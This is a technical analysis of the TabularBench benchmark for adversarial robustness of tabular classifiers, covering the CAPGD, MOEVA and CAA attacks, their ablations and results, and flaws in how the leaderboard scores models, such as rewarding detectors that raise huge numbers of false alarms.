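The plain step makes the model misclassify the row, but the total is now twice the sum of the debts, so the benchmark would count the attack as failed. The penalty didn't prevent this because the original row satisfies the rule, and the penalty only takes effect once a step has broken it. Repair sets the total to 0.3, which makes the row valid again, and the model still misclassifies it.

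However, the repair moved the row farther from the original, from a distance of 0.30 to 0.49, just inside the limit of 0.5. With a step of 0.32, the repaired row would have been at 0.52, over the limit. The repair could also have undone the attack if the model had associated a high total with a good outcome.

### MOEVA

MOEVA keeps a population of altered versions of one row, breeds new versions from them and discards the worst. Simonetto and colleagues introduced it in their 2021 paper. It has three objectives, all of which it tries to make small:

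| Objective | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| the model's probability for the critical class | below the decision threshold |
| distance from the original row | at most $\epsilon$ |
| total penalty for broken rules | zero |

CAPGD subtracts the penalty from the loss and follows one number. MOEVA keeps the three apart.

MOEVA starts with a population of copies of the original row. Starting with random rows worked less well in preliminary experiments, probably because the original already satisfies every rule. In each generation, MOEVA picks parent rows and creates children by crossover, in which a child takes a stretch of columns from one parent and the rest from the other. It then randomly changes some of the children's mutable features within their permitted ranges. Finally, it selects which rows to keep for the next generation.

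Rows that no other row dominates survive first. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Suppose there are three valid rows: A has a probability of 0.45 and a distance of 0.3, B has 0.60 and 0.4, and C has 0.70 and 0.1. A dominates B. A and C don't dominate each other, because A is closer to fooling the model and C is closer to the original. If too many rows are undominated, the algorithm (a variant of a standard method, R-NSGA-III) chooses a varied selection of them.

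This makes the search broad but also wasteful. An unaltered copy of the original is useless to the attacker, but no candidate can dominate it because its distance and penalty are both zero. The search can also discard a row that already fools the model. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on a TabTransformer for loans, MOEVA's success rate peaked at 100 generations and then fell, and they argue that the search had discarded valid adversarial examples. With a population ten times larger, the success rate kept rising, but the run took 3.4 times as long. Saving every success in a separate list would presumably fix the problem with less extra computation.

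MOEVA's standard setting is 100 generations of 100 children, with about 200 survivors. This takes roughly 10,000 model queries per row, whereas CAPGD computes about 20 gradients, ten from each of its two starting points. MOEVA needs only the model's output scores and the list of rules, so it can also attack models without gradients, such as random forests and XGBoost.

### Cheap attack first

CAA sets aside the rows that the model already misclassifies and runs CAPGD on the rest. It then checks whether each result is a valid adversarial example, and runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed to produce one. The model gets credit for a row only if both methods fail.

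The time saved depends on how many rows CAPGD attacks successfully. On the phishing data, CAPGD alone lowers a TabTransformer's accuracy from 93.6% to 10.9% in about a second, leaving MOEVA only about one row in nine to attack. CAA takes 17 seconds in total, compared with 75 for MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeds, so running it first makes CAA 8 to 16% slower than MOEVA alone.

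### How it compares with earlier attacks

Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA on 20 models with ordinary training, one for each combination of four datasets and five network designs, and compared it with CAPGD and four other attacks. Two of these, CPGD and MOEVA, are their earlier methods. LowProFool is a gradient attack for continuous features. BF* is a graph search that divides each numerical feature into 150 bins and looks for a path with low total weight to a row that the model gets wrong.

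The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for nine of the 20 models, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Dataset, network | Clean | CPGD | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds: BF* / MOEVA / CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 93.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 33 / 75 / 17 |
| URL, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 93.2 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 58 / 90 / 73 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 154 / 124 / 83 |
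| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 149 / 49 / 13 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 191 / 60 / 57 |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 924 / 107 / 116 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 816 / 157 / 182 |
| WiDS, RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 77.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 2,520 / 52 / 49 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 73.1 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10,472 / 77 / 25 |

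CAA has the lowest or joint lowest result for 19 of the 20 models. The exception is STG on the loan data, where BF*'s result is 0.6 points lower but takes more than three times as long. Across all models, CAPGD succeeds on 477 rows where MOEVA and BF* both fail, MOEVA succeeds on 953 where the other two fail, and BF* alone succeeds on only five. This is a good reason to run CAPGD and MOEVA together and leave out BF*.

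In Simonetto and colleagues' results, excluding the botnet data, the gradient attack CAPGD beats the search attack MOEVA on 10 of 15 models. This is better than their general description of gradient attacks on tables, which they call faster but less successful than search.

The comparison with older gradient attacks is weaker evidence for CAPGD than it looks. CAPGD fooled the models on 6,597 rows where neither CPGD nor LowProFool did, while CPGD succeeded on 132 rows in total and LowProFool on three. But CPGD's step size starts at a tenth of $\epsilon$ and, in a run of ten iterations, shrinks tenfold at every step. If each gradient has length one, the ten steps together cover at most 0.056, about a ninth of the permitted 0.5 (this reference's calculation). CPGD hardly left its starting point, so the result mostly shows that its schedule doesn't suit such a short run. LowProFool ran for 20,000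 iterations, but like BF* it can't account for relations between features, and every invalid row counts against it. The only earlier attacks in the comparison that handle these relations came from the same team as CAPGD.

### Which parts of CAPGD matter

Simonetto and colleagues also removed CAPGD's components one at a time. The table shows results for four of the 20 models, again as robust accuracy in per cent.

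| Dataset, network | Full CAPGD | No repair | No start from the original | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| LCLD, VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

The adaptive step size usually matters most. Repair makes a clear difference only on the loan data, which makes sense because the phishing rules are all inequalities and if-then rules, so there is nothing for it to repair. Both starting points help, though removing one also halves the number of attempts, which may explain some of the loss. The test doesn't include momentum, so the claim that every component contributes lacks evidence for momentum.

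### Why CAPGD fails on botnet traffic

CAPGD didn't fool any botnet detector on any row. To find out why, Simonetto and colleagues sorted the botnet dataset's 360 rules into groups and ran the attack with only some of them enforced.

| Rules in force | VIME (%) | TabNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all 360 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| one equation on packets sent, with 90 features | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| 34 limits on packet size | 0.0 | 31.4 |
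| 324 comparisons between two features | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| a random half of those comparisons | 93.2 | 84.5 |
| a random tenth of those comparisons | 11.3 | 43.0 |

The rules stop CAPGD on VIME and TabNet, since both networks are easy to fool once most of the rules are removed. The repair step needs a single feature on the left side of an equation, but the equation on packets sent has a sum on each side, so the repair probably can't enforce it. A gradient step is also very unlikely to make the two sums exactly equal. The rules include hundreds of comparisons as well, and their penalties pull the row in many directions at once. MOEVA is more effective under the full set of rules, reducing accuracy to 40.8% for VIME and zero for TabNet. STG's accuracy stays at 95.3% under both attacks and every selection of rules.

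### A failed attack is not a proof

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because an attack can miss errors. With $\Delta(x)$ again standing for the permitted changes to a row $x$,

$$\text{share of rows with no error anywhere in } \Delta(x) \ \le\ \text{share of rows where the attack finds no error}.$$

The accuracy that the benchmark publishes is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Getting a lower bound would require proving for each row that no permitted change causes an error, and the leaderboard doesn't report such proofs.

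A stronger attack can greatly lower one model's score but not another's, even if the two models score similarly under the standard attack. On the botnet data, RLN scores 94.0% and TabTransformer 95.3% under the standard attack. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled MOEVA's generations to 200, RLN fell to 24.1% and TabTransformer's score did not change. The published interval for RLN's original score was plus or minus 0.2 points. Such intervals measure how much a score varies when the same attack is rerun with different random numbers, so they don't indicate how far a stronger attack would lower it.

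For the same reason, a ranking may be wrong. If model A scores 80% and model B 75%, both scores are upper bounds, and A's true score may be lower than B's.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

RobustBench excludes some defences because they disrupt gradients, an effect called gradient masking. If a network's output changes in jumps, or if its predictions are so confident that the loss is almost flat, the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction.

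RobustBench issues a warning when the gradient-free attack causes a further drop of more than 0.2 points. The same test on CAA would compare CAPGD's result with the result after MOEVA, and by this reference's count it would trigger a warning for 16 of the 20 models above. None of these models had a defence, so deliberate masking can't be the reason. On tables, the rules and feature types interfere with gradients for every model. A more useful test would check whether the gap is wider for a defended network than for an undefended one of the same design.

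Adaptive attacks, each designed for a specific defence, are a stronger safeguard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the researchers who proposed them had tried to use adaptive attacks in their own evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A 2021 survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, also recommends designing such attacks by hand.

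The "adaptive" in CAA's name refers to its step size, which adjusts to the progress of the search, and not to tailoring the attack to each defence. The suite runs the same two methods against every defence, which makes scores comparable, but a defence could score well by blocking only those two. Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with the benchmark, also call for testing defended tabular models with attacks tailored to the defence.

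Some cheaper checks can reveal an overestimate without a custom attack:

- Run the search for longer. If the score keeps falling, as RLN's did, the published figure is too high.
- Raise $\epsilon$. True robust accuracy can't rise as a result, but STG's score on the loan data rises from 38.5% at $\epsilon = 1$ to 48.9% at $\epsilon = 5$. The attack must be missing errors at the larger limit.
- Count a row as fooled if any of several runs fools the model on it. The published scores are averages over five runs, so this could only lower them.
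- Try adversarial examples made against other models.

The last check has already revealed a large error. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a random forest on the loan data directly, using MOEVA, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 22.3%. They then tested the same forest on rows that CAA had generated against neural networks, and its accuracy fell to 5.3% on the most damaging of the five sets. The direct attack had therefore overstated the forest's robustness by at least 17 points. The direct attack lowered accuracy more on most of the other tree models, so neither method can replace the other.

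### One team, one attack

The same team built the benchmark and designed its only default attack. They have no obvious reason to favour one network over another, but any type of error their attack misses is left out of the whole ranking. Training makes this worse. The defended networks in the CAA paper were trained on examples made by projected gradient descent, and CAPGD is a refinement of that method, so a network may have learned to resist this style of attack without becoming robust in general. The TabularBench software can even train a model on examples from CAA itself, which means the model is then tested with the same attack it was trained on.

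MOEVA uses no gradients, so a network that has only learned to resist gradient attacks should still fail against it. Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 experiments provide some evidence for this. MOEVA succeeded on 97.5% of rows against an undefended loan model. It still succeeded on 94.9% after the model was retrained on examples from CPGD, a gradient attack, and on 85.2% after the model was retrained on MOEVA's own examples. Retraining against the gradient attack therefore gave little protection against MOEVA's genetic search, although this may be partly because CPGD's examples were weak training data.

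The same experiments also show the limits of that reply. On botnet traffic, retraining on MOEVA's examples cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.8%. CPGD had never worked on that dataset, so no other effective attack tested the retrained model, and the results don't show whether it had become robust in general or only to MOEVA. To reach a success rate of 84% on the loan data, MOEVA needed 12 generations against the undefended model and 100 generations against the defended ones. A fixed limit of 100 generations is therefore more than enough for an undefended network but barely enough for a defended one, which could make defences look better than they are.

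For adversarially trained networks, the CAA paper reports only the combined score. Separate scores for CAPGD and MOEVA would show how much MOEVA's genetic search contributed, and they would require no extra experiments because CAA already runs the two methods one after the other.

Others can also add attacks, because the code and the trained models are public. Simonetto and colleagues hope that the models will encourage people to develop better attacks, but they ask contributors for new models and defences. The leaderboard also has no column like RobustBench's "best known" accuracy for results from stronger attacks.

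### Attacks published since

The most relevant outside attack is *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025). It mines the relation rules from the data instead of using handwritten ones. The mining uses a database method that looks for combinations of conditions that almost never occur together. A gradient attack suited to mixed feature types then alters the row, and a solver adjusts the result until it satisfies the mined rules.

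The Luxembourg team had tried a similar combination in 2021 and abandoned it. When the team ran a solver after an ordinary gradient attack, every altered botnet row became valid, but the model classified all of them correctly. Ben-Tov and colleagues get better results, and they attribute this to an attack that breaks fewer rules before the solver starts and a solver step that tries to preserve the misclassification. They report that, across three datasets and two network designs, their method produced more valid adversarial examples than earlier attacks and changed fewer features.

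That doesn't settle whether CaFA is stronger than CAA. The CaFA paper's table of earlier work lists the 2021 versions of CPGD and MOEVA but not CAA. The paper also counts a row as valid if it obeys the mined rules, and it limits the attacker by the number of changed features and the largest standardised change, whereas CAA uses the $\ell_2$ distance. A success rate under one set of conditions is therefore little evidence of the success rate under the other.

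Other new attacks are even harder to compare. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a black-box attack that uses only the model's decisions. It reports targeted success rates above 95%, but on datasets that aren't in TabularBench, such as Titanic passengers and tic-tac-toe positions. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) searches inside a compressed representation of the data, so that altered rows look less like outliers. It compares its attack with standard gradient attacks and similar compression methods. On one credit dataset, where the representation reproduced the data poorly, attacks of this type succeeded on less than 18.1% of rows, while the standard gradient attacks succeeded on at least 54.6%.

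Researchers now use both suites as ready-made attacks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to large pre-trained tabular models, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA for its tabular tests. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of CAA with an outside attack on the benchmark's own models under the same rules and distance limit.

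## What clean and robust accuracy count

The benchmark computes a score from the attack's successes and failures. TabularBench computes this score only for the critical class, and Simonetto and colleagues attack only the rows of that class that the model classifies correctly.

Suppose the test data contain $n$ critical rows. The model classifies $c$ of them correctly, and for $s$ of those $c$ rows the attack finds a valid altered row that the model gets wrong. Then

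$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{c-s}{n},$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{s}{c} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A row on which the attack fails, or produces only an invalid result, still counts as correct.

The TabularBench paper doesn't write these formulas out, and its description could also mean that robust accuracy divides by the number of attacked rows, $c$. The botnet results rule that out. Many detectors score 95.3% both before and after the attack, so the attack changed none of their correct predictions, and dividing by $c$ would have given them 100%.

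### From one measure to another

On the loan data, the STG network with adversarial training has a clean accuracy of 15.6% and a robust accuracy of 12.1%. Out of every 1,000 defaulted loans, it recognises 156 without the attack and 121 under it. The attack therefore succeeds on 35 of the 156 loans, or about 22%. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 100% gives about 88%, which is not the attack's success rate because it includes the 844 loans that the network misclassifies even without the attack.

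The same conversion changes how several other loan models look. In the table below, Cutmix is the method that mixes pairs of real rows, and CTGAN is one of the generators of artificial rows. The last column was calculated for this reference.

| LCLD model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, ordinary training | 69.5 | 7.9 | 89 |
| STG, ordinary training | 66.4 | 53.6 | 19 |
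| STG, adversarial training | 15.6 | 12.1 | 22 |
| STG, adversarial training with Cutmix rows | 37.6 | 36.2 | 4 |
| STG, adversarial training with CTGAN rows | 82.0 | 81.2 | 1 |

STG's robust accuracy fell from 53.6% to 12.1% with adversarial training because the adversarially trained network recognises far fewer defaults even before the attack. The attack overturns about a fifth of the network's correct answers with or without adversarial training. Likewise, the Cutmix and CTGAN versions are 45 points apart in robust accuracy, although the attack hardly works on either.

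The success rate can't replace robust accuracy, though. If a network recognised only one default in 1,000, and still recognised it after the attack, the attack's success rate would be zero even though the network missed the other 999. The two numbers measure different things, but either can be calculated from the other if the clean score is known.

Success rates from other papers need more care because the denominator varies. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the rate as the share of all generated adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. They add that robust accuracy equals one minus this rate only if the attack starts only from correctly classified rows. If an attack also runs on rows the model already gets wrong, those errors count as successes, and the rate for the STG network above would be 88%. TabularBench attacks only correctly classified rows, but its success rate and robust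 accuracy still don't add up to one, because the denominator of its robust accuracy includes the rows the model already got wrong.

Invalid rows cause a similar problem. Suppose an attack runs on 100 correctly classified rows and returns 60 invalid rows, 30 valid rows that fool the model and 10 valid rows that don't. TabularBench would report a success rate of 30%, while a paper that counted only the valid rows would report 75%.

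### The "ID" column is recall

Recall, the share of critical rows that a model flags, is $c/n$. So if the clean score in the "ID" column covers only the critical class, it should match the separate recall column. The two columns agree to six digits on the leaderboard's botnet entries and to three decimals for all 60 botnet models in the paper's detailed results.

The two columns differ slightly on the loan and phishing data. For example, the STG network has 15.6% in the ID column but a recall of 17.2%. The ID column probably comes from a sample of the critical rows, since the loan test set has roughly 61,000 defaulted loans and Simonetto and colleagues report timing the attack on 1,000 examples per dataset. A gap of 1.6 points is well within chance for a sample of 1,000 rows.

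Overall accuracy is a different matter, as these models show.

| Dataset, model | ID (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabNet, adversarial training | 99.5 | 99.4 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| WiDS, TabNet, adversarial training | 98.4 | 98.4 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| LCLD, STG, adversarial training | 15.6 | 17.2 | 78.8 | 43.2 |
| LCLD, TabNet, adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 0.0 |

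The phishing TabNet in the first row has an overall accuracy of only 70%, although its clean accuracy of 99.5% and robust accuracy of 91.8% make it look almost perfect and hard to attack. Since half of the test addresses are legitimate, it raises a false alarm on about 59% of legitimate sites, which makes it unusable as a filter.

Because ID scores exclude false alarms, comparing them with and without adversarial training is also an unreliable way to measure how much clean accuracy the training loses, though it is the most natural one. For phishing, adversarial training raises TabNet's ID score from 93.4% to 99.5% but lowers its overall accuracy from 94.6% to 70.0%. That drop comes entirely from false alarms.

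The phishing TabTransformer does much better. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate against it from 90% to 40%, while its false alarms on legitimate addresses rose only from about 6% to 8%. Readers need the accuracy column to see that this improvement is real.

### Twelve botnet rows for 31,000 false alarms

Simonetto and colleagues include a screenshot of their leaderboard from 12 June 2024, filtered to show STG networks on the botnet data. The screenshot shows each score to about six digits, enough to work out how many rows it was calculated from.

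The test set has roughly 407 botnet rows, and the top entry's recall of 0.982801 is 400/407. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 0.0127069, so the 400 correct alarms are part of a total of

$$\frac{400}{0.0127069} \approx 31{,}479,$$

of which 31,079 are false. Together with the 7 missed botnet rows, that makes 31,086 errors. The printed accuracy of 0.435641 means that these errors are 56.4359% of the test set, which must therefore have 55,082 rows.

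A lower entry, for STG with ordinary training and no artificial rows, provides a check. Its recall of 0.953317 is 388/407 and its precision of 0.982278 is 388/395, so it missed 19 positives and raised 7 false alarms. Those 26 errors in 55,082 rows give an accuracy of 0.999528, exactly as printed. The counts also reproduce both entries' Matthews correlation coefficients.

Here are all seven entries in the screenshot, in leaderboard order. TVAE and WGAN also generate artificial rows. The counts were calculated for this reference.

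| Training | Artificial rows | Robust (%) | Botnet rows still caught (of 407) | False alarms (of 54,675) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | TVAE | 98.3 | 400 | 31,079 | 0.07 |
| ordinary | TVAE | 96.1 | 391 | 6,038 | 0.23 |
| adversarial | CTGAN | 96.0 | 390.8 | 3,863 | 0.29 |
| adversarial | WGAN | 95.3 | 388 | 7 | 0.97 |
| ordinary | none | 95.3 | 388 | 7 | 0.97 |
| ordinary | CTGAN | 95.3 | 388 | 48 | 0.92 |
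| ordinary | Cutmix | 95.3 | 388 | 7 | 0.97 |

(The 390.8 is an average over five runs of the attack.)

The three highest entries are the three worst detectors in the table, and the plain network in fifth place is close to ideal. The top entry catches 12 more botnet rows than the plain network but raises 31,072 more false alarms, or about 2,600 for each extra catch. It flags 57% of all harmless traffic, so an administrator would quickly switch it off.

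Flagging more traffic raises more false alarms, but it also raises a model's robust accuracy in two ways. The model classifies more botnet rows correctly before the attack, so $c$ is larger, and it is also harder to attack. Suppose a model flags every row with a score above 0.5. If the attack can lower a botnet row's score from 0.9 to 0.4, it succeeds. With a threshold of 0.3, the same network would still flag the altered row and would count as robust on it.

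### Models that give everything the same answer

In the extreme case, a model that labels every row as critical has 100% clean and robust accuracy, so a model that distinguishes critical rows from the rest cannot score higher.

An image leaderboard doesn't have this problem, because it tests every class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes, a model that predicted the same class for every image would score 10%. Simonetto and colleagues argue that robust accuracy is the only relevant metric because they consider a single class, but testing only one class lets a model get the top score by always predicting that class.

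Models like this exist in the benchmark. Of the 270 in the paper's detailed results, 17 have a robust accuracy of 100.0%, and all 17 are useless, with Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.008 or less. (The counts in this passage are this reference's own.) For true and false positives $TP$ and $FP$ and true and false negatives $TN$ and $FN$, the coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

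For a constant model both the top and the bottom of this fraction are zero, and by convention its MCC is 0.

Models can also collapse in the other direction and classify every input as harmless. On the botnet data, such a model has an overall accuracy of 99.3% because nearly all the traffic is harmless, but its clean and robust accuracy are both zero. It therefore ranks at the bottom, where it doesn't mislead readers.

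A model that predicts the same class for nearly every row in a dataset can still be vulnerable to attack. One adversarially trained TabNet on the intensive-care data predicts death for every unaltered patient record, yet its robust accuracy is 37.4%, because the attack can find similar records for which the model predicts survival.

Simonetto and colleagues define a collapse as an MCC of zero, leave collapsed models out of the figures in the main text and report them in the appendix. But their main results table includes an adversarially trained TabNet for intensive care with an MCC of 0.003. This model has 98.4% clean and 58.4% robust accuracy, compared with 5.3% robust accuracy for an ordinary TabNet. Because its MCC is so close to zero, the higher robust accuracy is not good evidence of a successful defence.

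The paper's account of which models collapsed doesn't match its own results either. According to the text, adversarial training with any kind of artificial rows leads to collapse on the botnet data. In the table, most of those models did not collapse, and several have an MCC above 0.9. The claim is roughly true only for TabNet, as is a similar claim about the loan data. Overall, 42 of the 270 models have an MCC below 0.05, and 33 of the 42 are TabNets.

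To find the cause, the team compared artificial loan rows from WGAN, which it considered a problematic generator, with rows from two healthy generators. Density plots, three statistical tests and a detector trained to tell the generators apart revealed nothing peculiar about the WGAN rows. The four other network designs trained on the same rows and reached an MCC between 0.21 and 0.25, about normal for this dataset. The problem therefore seems to lie in how TabNet was trained or where its threshold ended up, and much less in the data.

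The threshold is a plausible cause, because many collapsed models still rank rows well. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. One TabNet for botnet detection catches no botnet rows but has an AUC of 0.986. Most of the collapsed TabNets for intensive care have an AUC of around 0.86, as good as the working models. The top STG entry in the screenshot has 0.981, against 0.988 for the plain network. The team tuned its models to maximise AUC, so the tuning didn't penalise a badly placed threshold. The threshold doesn't fully explain a few of the failures, such as two VIME networks for intensive care whose AUC of 0.482 is no better than guessing.

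Nearly collapsed models can also distort summary statistics. Simonetto and colleagues report that clean and robust accuracy correlate after adversarial training, with a coefficient of 1 on the botnet data. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus the accuracy lost to the attack, and most botnet models lose almost none. But a coefficient of 1 is still too high, because even among the working models, a VIME and an STG network with the same clean accuracy of 95.1% have robust accuracies of 85.5% and 95.1%. Two TabNets with clean accuracies of 0.2% and 1.5% probably stayed in the calculation, and two points near zero are enough to bring the coefficient close to 1.

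### Ways to count false alarms

The simplest remedy would be to exclude any model whose MCC or precision falls below a set minimum. The leaderboard already publishes both numbers, so this would need no new experiments.

The floor would have to be relative to the dataset, for instance half of the best MCC on it. Working botnet models reach an MCC of 0.97, but the best loan model has 0.26, so a common floor of 0.3 would exclude every loan model. On the botnet data, half of the best MCC is 0.49, a floor that would remove the top three entries in the screenshot and keep the other four.

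A precision floor is worse, because precision depends heavily on how common the critical class is. A model that flags every input has a precision of 0.7% on the botnet data and 50% on the phishing data. A floor of 50% would therefore accept a phishing detector that flags every input and exclude every loan model that catches a meaningful share of defaults.

With any floor, two models can both pass, and the one with more false alarms can still get the higher robust accuracy.

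Measuring robust accuracy at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this. The tester first sets each model's threshold so that every model flags the same share of harmless rows, say 0.1%, preferably using data outside the test set, and then runs the attack against that threshold. A constant model can meet the limit only by flagging nothing, so it scores zero. A model whose outputs separate the classes well but whose original threshold was bad isn't penalized for that threshold. Researchers often report results for malware and intrusion detectors this way because harmless files and connections vastly outnumber malicious ones.

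The false-positive rate has to suit the application. On the botnet data, even a rate of 1% allows 547 false alarms, which is more than the number of botnet rows. The plain STG network's 7 false alarms correspond to a rate of 0.013%. A leaderboard might reasonably publish two or three rates per dataset.

This remedy requires new attacks because the published scores can't be converted to a new threshold. Moving the threshold changes which altered rows fool the model, and a summary score doesn't show how many would at the new one. AUC is no substitute, since it averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept, and two models with the same AUC can differ widely at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

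A third option is to attack both classes. A model that flags everything would then score 100% on the critical rows and zero on the harmless ones. But few people want a harmless row to look harmful. The owner of an honest website doesn't try to make its address look like phishing, and borrowers don't try to be turned down. Someone might want to flood a detector with false alarms or get a competitor's site blocked, but that is a different threat model with different rules about what the attacker can change. Attacking both classes also takes longer. At the published speed for STG, attacking the 407 botnet rows takes less than a minute, while attacking all 54,675 harmless ones would take nearly two hours, though attacking a sample of them would be enough.

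A version that takes less compute attacks only the critical rows and averages the resulting accuracy with ordinary accuracy on the harmless rows. The published numbers are enough to calculate this average. On the botnet data, it is 70.7% for the top STG entry and 97.7% for the plain network. The table below gives the same average for the entries with the five highest robust accuracies on the phishing data (this reference's calculation).

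| URL model | Robust (%) | Legitimate sites flagged (%) | Average of robust accuracy and accuracy on legitimate sites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, ordinary training, WGAN rows | 95.2 | 77 | 59 |
| TabNet, ordinary training, CTGAN rows | 94.8 | 60 | 68 |
| TabNet, adversarial training | 91.8 | 59 | 66 |
| STG, adversarial training | 90.0 | 22 | 84 |
| TabNet, adversarial training, CTGAN rows | 89.9 | 20 | 85 |

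The top three models again flag most of the legitimate sites. The average moves them well below the other two. It is a crude measure because, after adjusting for class size, it treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are in practice. Of these remedies, the fixed false-positive rate is the best for a future version of the leaderboard. The quickest safeguard when reading the current version is to check the MCC column before the robust accuracy column.

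### What the five seeds vary

In their detailed results, Simonetto and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.000 in clean accuracy over the five random seeds for each of the 270 models.

The clean scores show zero spread everywhere, which almost certainly means that each entry has one trained network and the seeds only change the attack. Training starts from random weights, so training each network five times would have given at least slightly different clean scores. The spread in robust accuracy therefore comes from randomness in the attack. It is usually below one percentage point, and the largest value, 4.9 points, is for an ordinary VIME network on the botnet data.

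So the intervals don't measure how much a training method's results would change if the model were trained again. When TabNet collapses on the botnet data after adversarial training, the cause could be the method or one unlucky run. Small differences between training methods could also have either cause. A bank that retrained the winning design might get a noticeably different score, and it couldn't estimate the difference from the published intervals.

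### How much the choice of rows matters

The test rows are a sample as well. Another 407 botnet rows from the same source would have given slightly different scores. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent rows, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.953$ and $n = 407$, this is 2.1 points either way. For lower scores it is wider.

| Rows tested | Margin near 95% | Margin near 70% | Margin near 50% |
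|---|---|---|---|
| 407 | ±2.1 | ±4.5 | ±4.9 |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.8 | ±3.1 |

The second line probably applies to the phishing and loan data, if the sample was 1,000 rows. The malware scores may be less precise. All twenty in the main table are whole percentages, which suggests either rounding or a test on only 100 rows. With 100 rows, the margin for a score near 95% would be 4.3 points, too wide to rank the malware models.

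Comparing two models' margins of error is too cautious when both are tested on the same rows, because some rows are hard for both. A better comparison uses only the rows that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of those rows.

The leaderboard doesn't show which rows the top STG entry and the plain network each missed, only that the top entry missed 7 and the plain network 19. If the 7 are all among the 19, the top entry is right on all 12 rows where the two disagree, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. If the two sets of misses don't overlap at all, it is right on 19 of the 26 rows where they disagree, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Either way, the difference is probably real. The top entry catches more botnet traffic because it flags more traffic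 of every kind.

The rest of the models in the screenshot are statistically tied. Second place leads the plain network by three rows. Even if the two models differed only on those three rows, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in four. On the botnet data, a lead of fewer than six rows, or about 1.5 points, can never pass the usual 5% significance test. If the two models tend to miss different rows, a significant lead can require a dozen rows or more. Large gaps, such as the one between the ordinary VIME network at 40.8% and the STG networks at 95%, pass easily.

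On the phishing data, TabTransformer and RLN with adversarial training score 56.7% and 56.2%, and another sample could easily reverse their order. Adding CTGAN-generated rows to TabTransformer's training data raises its score to 66.0%, a gain well beyond sampling error on 1,000 rows, though a different training run might shrink it.

All of these margins assume that the rows are independent, and the botnet rows probably aren't. If they all come from the Neris botnet, many may be near-copies. The 19 rows that so many detectors miss could all be the same kind of connection. The effective sample would then be much smaller than 407, and no formula could estimate from these rows how well the detectors would do against a different botnet.

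## Attack budgets in distance and computation

An attack in TabularBench has two budgets: how far it may move a row from the original, and how long it may search for a move that fools the model. Raising the distance limit $\epsilon$ makes the attacker stronger, so the true robust accuracy can fall. A longer search does not change the true robust accuracy. The reported score is an upper bound on that accuracy, and more search should bring it closer to the true value, provided the attack keeps the successes it has already found (MOEVA sometimes discards them). If a model's score falls from 60% to 30% when $\epsilon$ doubles, both scores may be right, but the same fall from doubling only the search time means the first score was too high.

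### Two ways to measure a change

For a change $\delta$ with one entry per feature, the two usual distances are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

Suppose an attacker moves one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4. The $\ell_2$ distance is 0.5 and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.4. Moving a third feature by 0.4 raises the $\ell_2$ distance to 0.64, but the $\ell_\infty$ distance stays at 0.4 because it depends only on the largest change.

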